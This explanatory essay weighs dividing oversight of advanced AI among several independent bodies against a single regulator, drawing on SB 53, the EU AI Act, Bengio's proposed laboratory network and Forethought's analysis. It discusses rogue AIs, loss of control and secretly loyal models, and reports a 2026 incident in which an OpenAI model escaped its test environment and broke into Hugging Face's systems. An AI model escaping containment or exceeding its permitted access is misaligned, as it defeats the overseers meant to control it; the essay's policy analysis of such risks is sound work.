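# Dividing the governance of advanced AI among several independent bodies

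## What it means to divide the governance of AI

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) means steering how people build, release and use AI systems. The tools for doing so include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions (Maas, *Advanced AI governance*, 2023). As AI systems have grown more capable, governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for the companies that build the strongest ones. People disagree about how many bodies should oversee AI. Some want several that do not answer to one another, so that no single failure or seizure of control is decisive. Others want one body, or several under a coordinator. Still others think it is too early to settle the structure while AI systems remain limited.

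Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its newly trained AI model could help an unskilled person break into computer networks. The disagreement is easiest to see in the single decision of whether the company may release the model.

When a single body governs AI, it writes the standard, tests the model and decides whether to approve it. The company knows whom it has to persuade, and the public can hold the same body responsible for the decision. If that decision is wrong, only a court or a legislature can correct it.

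When three independent bodies oversee a model, each examines it and reaches its own finding, and none can give the others orders. Whether the model can be released then depends on the rule for combining their findings. If all three must consent, the strictest body in effect decides, while if one approval is enough, the company has to persuade only the most lenient. If two bodies approve and one objects, the release is blocked under a unanimity rule but permitted under a majority rule. A proposal for three overseers is therefore incomplete until it specifies how their findings will be combined.

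In the arrangement with three bodies and a coordinator, the three bodies still examine the model, while the coordinator, a fourth office, sets the timetable, passes evidence between them and handles disagreements. If the coordinator can overrule all three, the arrangement is close to a single body with three advisers, but if it can only call meetings, the three remain about as independent as they would be without it.

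At present, the company largely makes this decision itself. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time of release, but the developer needs nobody's approval to release it. Chesterman (2026) adds in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms also decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Each of the three arrangements would therefore take a decision away from the firms, and a person can favour that without having a view on how many bodies should make the decision instead.

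### The main terms

An overseer is any body that sets rules for AI developers, checks them or can stop them. It may be public, like a government agency, or private, like an auditing firm. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models. SB 53 defines such a developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

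Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary and there is no agreed numerical threshold. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses a related term, high-level machine intelligence, for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the looser definition but not the stricter one because it could not do physical work or cost too much to run. A law that took effect when AGI was reached would need to specify which definition applies.

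Cihon and colleagues also define terms for arrangements between countries, and most of these terms apply equally well within one country. Centralisation places the governance of an issue under one body. Fragmentation means that several bodies work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and rules. A regime complex is a set of three or more international arrangements on one issue whose memberships overlap and whose rules affect one another, sometimes awkwardly.

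Polycentric governance is governance by many centres of authority that decide separately but adjust to one another. This adjustment distinguishes it from mere fragmentation. In a small example from March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the state's frontier AI law into line with California's (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), though California had no authority to demand the change. Chesterman accepts that polycentric governance allows experiment and lets institutions learn from each other, but he thinks this is a hopeful reading of international affairs when international law itself has lost standing.

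Centralisation is a matter of degree. Cihon and colleagues place trade towards the centralised end, because the World Trade Organization covers most of it, and the environment, with its hundreds of overlapping treaties, well towards the other. Whether oversight counts as centralised also depends on the level of government. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), an Irish research centre's advice on implementing the European Union's AI law, compares a single national authority, which can build up expertise in one place, with several sector regulators, which know their own industries better but may find it harder to coordinate. It cites Spain as a country with a single AI regulator. Oversight is therefore centralised within Spain, but the Spanish regulator is one of at least 27 national authorities in the European Union.

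### Four ways to divide oversight

Oversight can be split by function, so that one body writes the standards, another inspects and another punishes. California comes fairly close under SB 53. Its Department of Technology reviews each year which models and companies the law should cover, its Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, and only its Attorney General can sue for penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own detailed safety practices and lets government bodies verify what the companies claim. This split keeps any one office from acting as rule-maker, investigator and prosecutor at once, but it provides no backup if an office fails. If the Office of Emergency Services overlooks a report, the Attorney General may never learn that there was a case to bring. SB 53 reduces this danger somewhat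 by protecting employees who take their concerns directly to the Attorney General.

Territory is a more familiar basis for dividing governance. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states have chosen different kinds of agency to lead, though. According to the accounting firm KPMG, New York's lead agency is an office within the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's is the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Each state can inspect the factories within its own borders, but a model that people use over the internet is available in all three states at once, so three agencies may end up asking the same developer about the same model.

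A government can also divide oversight by type of system. One agency might oversee narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task such as reading X-rays, while another oversees AGI. Cihon and colleagues raise the possibility of a central body that deals only with high-risk applications, including high-level machine intelligence. The EU already has a version of this split. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, as the supervisor of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle much of the rest.

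This method is hard to apply at the boundary, because somebody has to decide when a system has passed from narrow to general, and the developer has a stake in the decision. Computing power is easier to check than ability, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition and whether developers can apply it before training begins. But the number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Dividing AI by use causes similar problems. Chesterman recounts a public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked that its general-purpose model Claude not make lethal decisions or carry out mass domestic surveillance. If civilian and military AI had separate overseers, it would be unclear which should handle such a dispute.

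The remaining method is duplication, in which several bodies have the same task. Connecticut began a pilot scheme of this type with a law passed in May 2026. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the state may select up to five private organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. These organisations are licensed private overseers, meaning private bodies that government authorises to set or check safety standards for developers. Duplication can provide the backup that division by function lacks, but only if at least two overseers examine the same model. If five organisations each take a fifth of the developers, each model is checked by only one of them.

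*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the EU structure as adequately resilient because, if one national authority fails, others may compensate. The paper adds that this resilience exists in the design and that no crisis has yet demonstrated it. It also reports that only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities they needed by early 2025, so most countries lacked at least one authority that could compensate for a failure elsewhere.

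### What makes an overseer independent

Several overseers add little protection if one minister or one company can steer them all, and an organisation chart does not reliably show whether one can. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has studied regulators' independence in older industries. Its report *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) drew on existing research and a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, most of them in fields such as energy, transport, communications and water. The findings concern an overseer's appointments, budget, legal powers, staff and information.

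The OECD gives as much weight to how the head of a body is chosen as to whether a government can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. It found that the formal appointment was relatively transparent, sometimes with parliamentary hearings, but that the choice of nominee could be opaque and open to political bargaining. Some governments use independent search committees to counter this.

A government can also control a regulator less visibly, through its budget. The OECD considers the source of a regulator's funds less important than how the government decides the amount, and it notes that annual budgets are easier to use as pressure than multi-year ones. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators*, which presents later OECD work, reports that more than a quarter of regulators can have their budgets changed even during the year, without the legislature's approval.

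Researchers often conflate two aspects of a body's legal powers. One is whether a minister can instruct the body on a particular case or overturn its decision. The other is whether the decision has any force. For example, a panel may be free to write whatever it likes about a new model but have no power to delay its release. The OECD thinks elected governments should set long-term strategy and leave individual cases to the regulator, so it does not treat every instruction as interference.

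A body with too few experts of its own has to rely on other people's. The Regulatory Review says about a quarter of regulators need the executive's permission to recruit, and the OECD found that industry generally pays better. For private auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. The paper also acknowledges that excluding every expert with a conflict could leave too few qualified auditors.

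Lack of information is probably the greatest weakness of AI overseers. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers hold the data and logs and control access to the models, and so largely control what evaluators test, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears. Outside evaluators have had to work with restricted access and very short deadlines. Developers have some reason to be cautious, because access can expose trade secrets and personal information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out this risk and adds that outsiders can use even an ordinary programming interface to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. The paper also suggests that an auditor with more data or computing power may be able to carry out some critical tests even when a company resists giving access to the model.

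A body can have some of these features and lack others. The EU's AI Office sits inside the Commission and has no legal independence, yet *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) concludes that its tasks give it some discretion in practice. A private evaluator may answer to no minister but depend on a developer for its fee and for access to the systems it evaluates. The OECD says that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one that is formally separate.

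Divided oversight requires the overseers to be somewhat independent of each other, as well as of governments and industry. Three agencies with separate heads and budgets may still rely on the same safety report, written by the developer.

### Dividing oversight and dividing development

Dividing oversight of AI, so that more than one body checks its development, is different from dividing the development itself among several companies, laboratories or countries. Either can happen without the other. Several aircraft makers can answer to one aviation authority, and a group of governments could build AI in a single joint laboratory while several bodies inspected it. Proposals for global AI institutions often blur this distinction. Chesterman lists among the popular models both the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the European laboratory where countries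 carry out physics research together. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee development, while a laboratory modelled on CERN would develop AI and need overseers of its own.

How many developers should build AGI and how many bodies should oversee them are separate questions, though people often use an argument about one to settle the other. The fear that a single company or state could use AGI to dominate everyone else is a reason to have several developers, or to tightly control the only one, but it doesn't show that several overseers are better than one. The reason to have several overseers is the fear of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees or some other outside interest. That fear has no bearing on how many companies should build AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe companies racing each other to market and treating safety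 measures as a hindrance. A reader who accepts that description could sensibly want fewer developers and more overseers.

Adding overseers would not in itself spread control of the technology either. Chesterman notes that a small number of firms control the computing power, the cloud services, and the development and deployment of frontier models. Those firms could keep that control no matter how many agencies oversaw them.

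### The overseers in December 2026

Frontier developers now deal with several kinds of overseer. In the United States these include state emergency and technology agencies, state attorneys general and a White House AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). New York's financial regulator will join them in January 2027. States have begun to provide for licensed private overseers, and six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The EU has its AI Office and national authorities, alongside the AI Board, Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum, whose November meeting is covered in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An international body to monitor AI safety is still a proposal, made by Finland and Norway and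 signed by 20 other countries, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

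## The case for several independent bodies

Supporters of several independent bodies fear that a single body could fail or fall into the wrong hands and leave nobody able to correct it. The most detailed versions of their argument are about the laboratories that build AI, not the bodies that oversee it, so only part of the argument supports having several overseers.

### A network of public laboratories

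The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) discusses "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anybody intended the harm. He supports regulation but doubts that it can be foolproof, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will skimp on safety when they compete, and criminals will ignore the law. He therefore wants a "Plan B", in which laboratories in several democracies develop AI systems that can defend people against rogue ones.

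The laboratories would be nonprofits with this defence as their only mission. Governments would provide most of their money but would not run them. Bengio rules out companies because investors expect growing revenue, which gives companies reasons to hide discoveries from rivals and build riskier products. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He also distrusts governments, since one that pays for a laboratory may want to use its advances against other countries or against political opponents at home. He therefore proposes that democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such aims. The laboratories' own rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

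Much of the research would stay secret, because terrorists or a rogue AI with internet access could study a published defence and design an attack that gets around it. Members would still share their results with one another, including advances that make AI more capable. Discoveries with safe uses, in medicine for instance, would go to universities and companies, and Bengio expects that some safety methods should go to every country.

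A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories' work, set their governance and safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and part of the funding. Bengio would link it to a global institution such as the United Nations, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries. In comments to a US advisory committee, he called the network "decentralized, coordinated and multilateral". The laboratories would not answer to any single government, but they would all follow the same standards, so an error in those standards would affect them all.

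Bengio wants several laboratories mainly because the whole world could be in danger if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then ceased to be a democracy. With comparable laboratories elsewhere, the remaining countries could still balance its power. He also argues that dictators can act quickly but tend to trust their own reading of events too much, while democratic decisions take many readings into account. He compares this to the difference between a statistical method that considers only the most likely explanation and one that weighs all the plausible ones.

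He also thinks research goes better when groups try different approaches and build on each other's results. Most of the advances that enabled deep learning, the method behind today's AI, came from a few laboratories. That is a reason to have more than one laboratory, though not necessarily many.

The network is also meant to protect against a laboratory losing control of an AI. If that laboratory was far ahead of the others, its AI could become the dominant power on the planet. If the laboratories had been sharing their progress, the rogue AI would instead face several safe AIs that were at least as capable. This is what Bengio means by avoiding a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

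### How Bengio's position has changed

Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, again suggested a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries. He also separated building AI from checking it, using the physics laboratory CERN as his example. As he describes it, CERN follows its host countries' regulations, and those countries have their own obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was created by a separate treaty.

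A year later he and 28 co-authors published a rather different plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, because the work requires a critical mass of talent in one place. The memo rejects separate national efforts as too weak and too expensive.

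The two plans also differ in purpose. Bengio's 2023 laboratories were meant to keep out national economic and military interests, while the 2025 partnership would offer its members stronger armed forces, more competitive industries and more bargaining power with the United States and China. The plans do not flatly contradict each other, because the partnership would help its members catch up, not dominate. But it would bring in the kind of national interest that Bengio had warned could start an arms race.

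*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) keeps the concerns behind the network. It names three dangers: weak actors could use AI to cause chaos, strong ones could gather too much power, and people could lose control of rogue AIs. In 2023 Bengio had classified harms mainly by whether anyone intended them and discussed concentrated power separately, but here he lists it alongside the other two dangers. He also shifts the emphasis from a coalition of democracies to the whole world. He argues that societies can flourish alongside advanced AI only if they recognise that the risks are global and manage the technology as a global public good that should benefit every country. That principle does not settle how many laboratories should build advanced AI.

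Bengio's statements in 2026 have been more about oversight. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued for licensing frontier AI and for making developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. In 2023 he had warned that licensing could concentrate power by leaving the most dangerous systems to a few laboratories. In October 2026 he signed an open letter with more than 400 other members of the scientific community. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signatories want one international body to standardise how developers contain their AI systems and to keep a record of every failure. Wanting a single register of accidents is consistent with wanting several laboratories.

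### One AGI project or several

Some plans for AGI would combine the leading Western efforts into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares this with keeping several projects. Its main topics are the effects on racing, concentration of power and the theft of models. Hadshar and Davidson call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

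When several projects compete, each has a reason to move fast and neglect safety. A merger would remove the competition between Western projects, but Hadshar and Davidson are not sure it would reduce racing by much. Teams within one project can still race each other, and governments could slow several projects through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

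Merging Western AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race between the United States and China. With all Western computing power in one place, the United States might gain a larger lead, which it could use to slow down when AI was about to exceed human abilities. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, a centre of chip manufacturing. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when AI was about to exceed human abilities.

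Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though less sure how much. The merged project would have more resources than any predecessor and no Western competitor. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would no longer need to win customers from a rival. The project would also become more closely tied to the US government because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, a president can be more involved in one project than in five.

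The most extreme worry about a single project is a coup. A small group could keep the best systems to itself or secretly train them to be loyal to particular people, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. To reduce the danger, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or investing in the media. But these limits would be matters of policy. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor, while a monopoly with enormous power could drop a rule it came to dislike.

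The third effect is on the risk of theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each, and probably help from government security agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might try earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would be more motivated, and they do not know which would matter more. They suspect that a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to keep trying.

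They think it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if, for example, it is impossible to secure more than one project or governments fail to regulate competing ones. Their guess also depends on how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with goals of its own below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought it was 50%, and that a single project would be more careful, could accept most of their analysis and still want the merger.

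Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could be an unchecked monopoly or have thorough checks on its power, and several projects could face well-aimed rules or ineffective ones that waste their time.

### The least secure laboratory

Critics can object that several projects are together only as secure as the weakest, since a thief has to succeed only once. Suppose four projects each run an independent 5% risk of having their best model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 19%. By this measure, a single merged project would be safer unless its own risk rose above 19%, almost four times the risk at each separate project. The risk might rise that far if the world's best-funded spies all concentrated on the merged project, but Forethought does not estimate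 how much harder they would try.

It suggests that the US government could address this problem by providing strong security for every project or requiring each project to have it. Companies would have a large financial incentive to comply if they could not operate otherwise. This would raise the security of the weakest project, which is the one that matters here, but it relies on a single government to set and enforce the standard.

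The objection is more serious for Bengio's network than for competing companies. Members of the network would share their advances, so a thief who broke into the least secure laboratory could take much of what the others had discovered, whereas companies keep secrets from each other and a thief who breaks into one gets only what that company knows. Each additional laboratory at the frontier is also another place from which an AI could escape. In the summer of 2026, as Riehl recounts, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers have since disclosed similar incidents.

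### Whether the laboratories could keep up with each other

Bengio's safeguard works only if the other laboratories have AI about as capable as the one that goes wrong. If one laboratory is far ahead, the others cannot contain its AI.

Computing power is very unequally distributed. Estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, cited in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), put the United States at over 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 14%, and the European Union at less than 5%, down from 12% at the start of 2023. The think tank Brookings reports that five American companies are likely to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that spending.

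Abecassis and colleagues think a coalition of countries could develop AI near the frontier. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it about $21 billion, which most countries could not afford alone but a group could. They also argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leading companies. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China, and the coalition might persuade some of those who left to return.

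According to Aventine, the policy researchers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball argued that the technological gap was too large to close, and that middle powers would do better to align with a superpower and make themselves hard to cut off. Leicht also expected the countries that paid for a joint project to fight over who controlled it. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty but thought countries should try anyway, if only to practise governing powerful systems together.

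A coalition that trailed the leaders by a few months might still be worth having, because it could give its members influence over international rules and a supply of AI that no foreign government could switch off. But Bengio described a different benefit in 2023, and a laboratory that provides these two may be of little use against a rogue AI from a more advanced competitor.

Sharing research is the obvious way to keep laboratories equally capable, but Bengio himself pointed out in 2024 that it can be dangerous. Some safety research, such as general methods for assessing risks, can be shared with everyone without harm. Other safety research also makes AI more capable. For instance, a safeguard that predicts whether an action will cause harm requires an AI that is better at prediction, and sharing it globally would increase all the risks he was trying to reduce. Restricting this work to trusted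 members limits the danger, but every new member makes a leak more likely. The network would have to share enough to keep its members equal without spreading dangerous knowledge to the weak actors described in his 2025 essay.

Several AIs might fail to stop a rogue AI even if they are equally capable, because attack can be easier than defence. If the rogue AI helped someone release a new pathogen, the others could work on a vaccine and still be months too late. Having several laboratories offers more protection against a slow seizure of power, because the other laboratories have time to notice and resist it. This protection is also weaker if shared methods have given them all the same hidden flaw.

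### Experiment and learning

Research on other public institutions also supports the idea that independent groups learn from each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found many places where the users had written their own rules, watched each other and punished cheats, and where the resource had lasted. Many economists had assumed that people would ruin a shared resource unless the state controlled it or somebody owned it. In earlier research on policing around Indianapolis, Ostrom and her colleagues found that small independent departments served their residents at least as well as the large city force served similar neighbourhoods.

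Ostrom later applied this thinking to climate change. She argued that countries should not wait for one global treaty, because cities, regions and national governments could start with different policies, find out which worked and build the trust a treaty would need. A single authority that applies the same policy everywhere has nothing to compare it with. Ostrom recognised that having many centres also brings problems, because some places leave the effort to others, rules conflict, and polluters can move to where the rules are weaker.

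Her argument suits some parts of AI oversight better than others. Fishers can see within a few seasons that their catch is shrinking, and they can watch their neighbours' boats. Two AI overseers that use different tests can also soon see which test finds more faults, and they can compare incident-reporting systems in the same way. But a standard that is too weak to prevent a catastrophe may look adequate until the catastrophe happens, and by then it is too late to copy another body's better rule. Monitoring is also harder when developers control most of the information.

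Some of her findings might also apply inside organisations. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) builds them into a formal model of companies in which both people and AI systems make decisions. One rule he examines is the graduated sanction, a penalty that starts small and increases with repeated offences.

The history of world trade shows that separate agreements can grow into a strong institution. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries had signed in 1947 as a temporary measure. Over eight rounds of negotiation, its growing membership cut tariffs and extended the rules. In the 1970s, some members went further and signed optional codes on matters such as subsidies and technical standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO)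 brought most of these rules and codes together in 1995. Under the WTO, a country that lost a case could no longer block the ruling on its own, as it could under GATT.

People who favour several bodies can point out that the modest agreement worked when the comprehensive one had failed, and that countries gained from it long before they had a central institution. However, the process took almost half a century. A government that sets a tariff too high can lower it in the next round, while some mistakes with advanced AI may be permanent. The process also ended with a central body, so supporters of centralisation can cite it as evidence too.

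More recent events support having several bodies, because one country was able to disable a central institution. The United States refused to approve new members of the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to decide cases since December 2019. A losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing to a body that doesn't function. In 2020 a group of members partly replaced the appeals body with a separate arrangement to hear appeals among themselves.

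### From developers to overseers

The argument about power applies to overseers as well as developers. An overseer that can stop an AI project can also favour one company over another, or ignore a government's misuse of a model. A second overseer with its own powers can object publicly or withhold its consent, though this doesn't help if one president can steer every overseer. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a broader case, arguing that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. It draws on the separation of powers and federalism to propose ways for all four to check one another. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies because it presupposes a political system that can distribute power.

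Equal computing power matters much less for overseers than for frontier developers. Overseers do not have to defeat a rogue AI that one of them has built, so they do not need data centres to match the developers', and three inspectorates would cost far less than three frontier laboratories. But expertise is scarce, and three bodies may have to compete for the same few specialists, which could leave each with too few.

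In Bengio's network, the other laboratories are supposed to contain the damage after one has failed. A second overseer, by contrast, is most useful before anything goes wrong, because it may notice what the first missed, provided the two do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Racing has no close equivalent among overseers because they do not compete to build anything, although they could compete to attract developers by being lenient. The danger of theft partly carries over, because an overseer that only reads a company's reports has little worth stealing, but one that keeps a copy of the weights for its own tests is another target. This is a reason to let fewer bodies hold the weights than have a say in whether the company may release the model.

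Not everyone who wants several developers also wants several overseers. One arrangement that Forethought would like to see explored would let several projects continue but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. The projects would still check each other's power, and the central body would keep them from racing.

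## The case for a single body

A central body that approved each large training run, as Forethought suggests exploring, would need to be strong enough to refuse a powerful company or government. Cihon and colleagues looked at how trade, environmental and security institutions gained such strength and what disadvantages came with it. They wrote in 2020, before any country had a frontier AI law, and compared international bodies, so some of their lessons apply only loosely to a national agency.

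### Power, cost and conflicting mandates

Cihon and colleagues' main example of a powerful central body is the WTO. Its members have to treat all other members equally, a principle that became the basis of world trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties have also avoided trade restrictions for fear of a clash with the WTO. Cihon and colleagues present this "chilling effect" as a sign of the WTO's power, but it is also a risk of centralisation. If a central AI body focused mostly on national security, other officials might hesitate to protect privacy or competition.

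They also doubt that structure explains all of this power. The United States backed the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which may just have given American power an institutional form. If the leading AI countries do not want international rules, a central body will not change their minds, and setting one up could divert political attention that existing bodies need.

Environmental governance has no equivalent of the WTO. When two environmental treaties overlap, neither secretariat has to defer to the UN Environment Programme, which has led to turf wars, waste and contradictory policies.

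The best-known contradiction concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers needed substitutes, and the bodies running the treaty encouraged HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to limit, so governments were promoting them under one treaty and trying to reduce them under another. The members of the Montreal Protocol resolved the conflict with the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades after the original treaty, and gave themselves many years to carry it out.

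A single environmental authority could have told its ozone and climate specialists to resolve the conflict much sooner. It might still have chosen HFCs at first, because the ozone layer was the more urgent problem and many of the older chemicals warm the climate even more, but it could have planned earlier to replace HFCs. Governments eventually fixed the problem without a central authority, by amending the treaty that had caused it. The case is therefore better evidence that divided bodies are slow to fix a contradiction than that they cannot fix one.

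Separate AI regulators could impose contradictory rules. A privacy regulator might tell a developer to delete its records of what people asked a model, while a safety regulator might want those records kept for investigating attacks. If both insisted, the developer would have to choose which rule to break. A single agency responsible for both privacy and safety would have to set one retention period.

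Centralisation can also save money. Cihon and colleagues point out that each separate institution needs its own secretariat, meetings, reports and scarce machine-learning experts. The costs fall hardest on poorer countries and on campaign groups, which cannot send people to every meeting. Adding bodies may therefore give these countries and groups less of a say, although each new body seems to offer another chance to take part.

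### Slowness, brittleness and capture

Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. If they had started work on an AI treaty in December 2015, when OpenAI was announced, and moved at the same pace, the treaty would be taking effect about now.

Talks tend to take longer as more countries join. In 1947, about twenty countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the later negotiators also wrote rules on services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Still, Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be a difficult case. Negotiations over a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both are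 true of AI. In the meantime, the leading states and companies can establish practices that negotiators may later have to accept.

The features that make a central institution stable may also stop it from adapting. The International Labour Organization, for instance, struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules and who could take part. When one body handles many issues, its failure harms all of them, whereas separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do as much damage. A public failure could also discredit the next proposal, even a better one.

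The risk of capture does not clearly favor either side. Lobbyists can win over one institution more easily than several, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they add that powerful companies and states can afford to send representatives to many institutions, while smaller groups cannot. A single body may also be easier for the public to watch.

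A central body also has to attract members, and strict rules put them off. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject binding targets, so they had each country make a pledge for the others to review. This let the president join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice, even though the other countries had weakened the agreement to bring it in.

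Anyone who designed a world AI body would face the same choice, because the countries that lead in AI have resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. A body with strict rules might have to start without some of these countries, while one that included them all might have little power over any of them. The body could begin with a small group of willing countries and add others later. Alternatively, separate treaties on, say, the testing of autonomous weapons and the liability for them would let a reluctant power sign one without the other, but this would give up part of what centralisation was meant to achieve.

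Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. If several bodies leave a gap, a government or a group of countries can set up another to fill it. A weak central body can make this harder, because governments may feel that they have already dealt with the issue and the body's officials may resist a competitor. Its designers can reduce this risk by making its powers expire unless members renew them, by setting fixed dates for renegotiation, or by choosing a structure that can take on new subjects one at a time. For now, Cihon and colleagues recommend watching how the existing bodies perform before deciding whether to centralise.

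### A new agency in the United States

A national legislature can create a central body without a treaty. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call on the US Congress to establish a new expert agency. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University policy centre, and Anna Lenhart is a policy fellow at George Washington University.

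Ramzanali and Lenhart think that the US government has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes and industries to cover new technology. They borrow the idea from "technical debt", a term the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the shortcuts that engineers take to finish a product on time. Each new feature built on a shortcut takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild the foundations. In the Roosevelt Institute interview *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), Ramzanali lists what he thinks Congress should have done years ago: pass a privacy law, update antitrust law, and deal with the harms of social media as they appeared.

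The Commerce Department took such a shortcut in June 2026, when it used export controls, which are meant for goods and technology going abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this way of regulating less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules made under a statute.

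The new agency would have authority over much more than frontier models. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data from surveillance and theft, and prepare for future technologies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one agency to handle all these tasks because the markets are connected. Developers train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run the training on cloud companies' computers, and reach people through search engines, browsers and app stores. An agency that oversaw only the models would miss much of what gives the companies their power.

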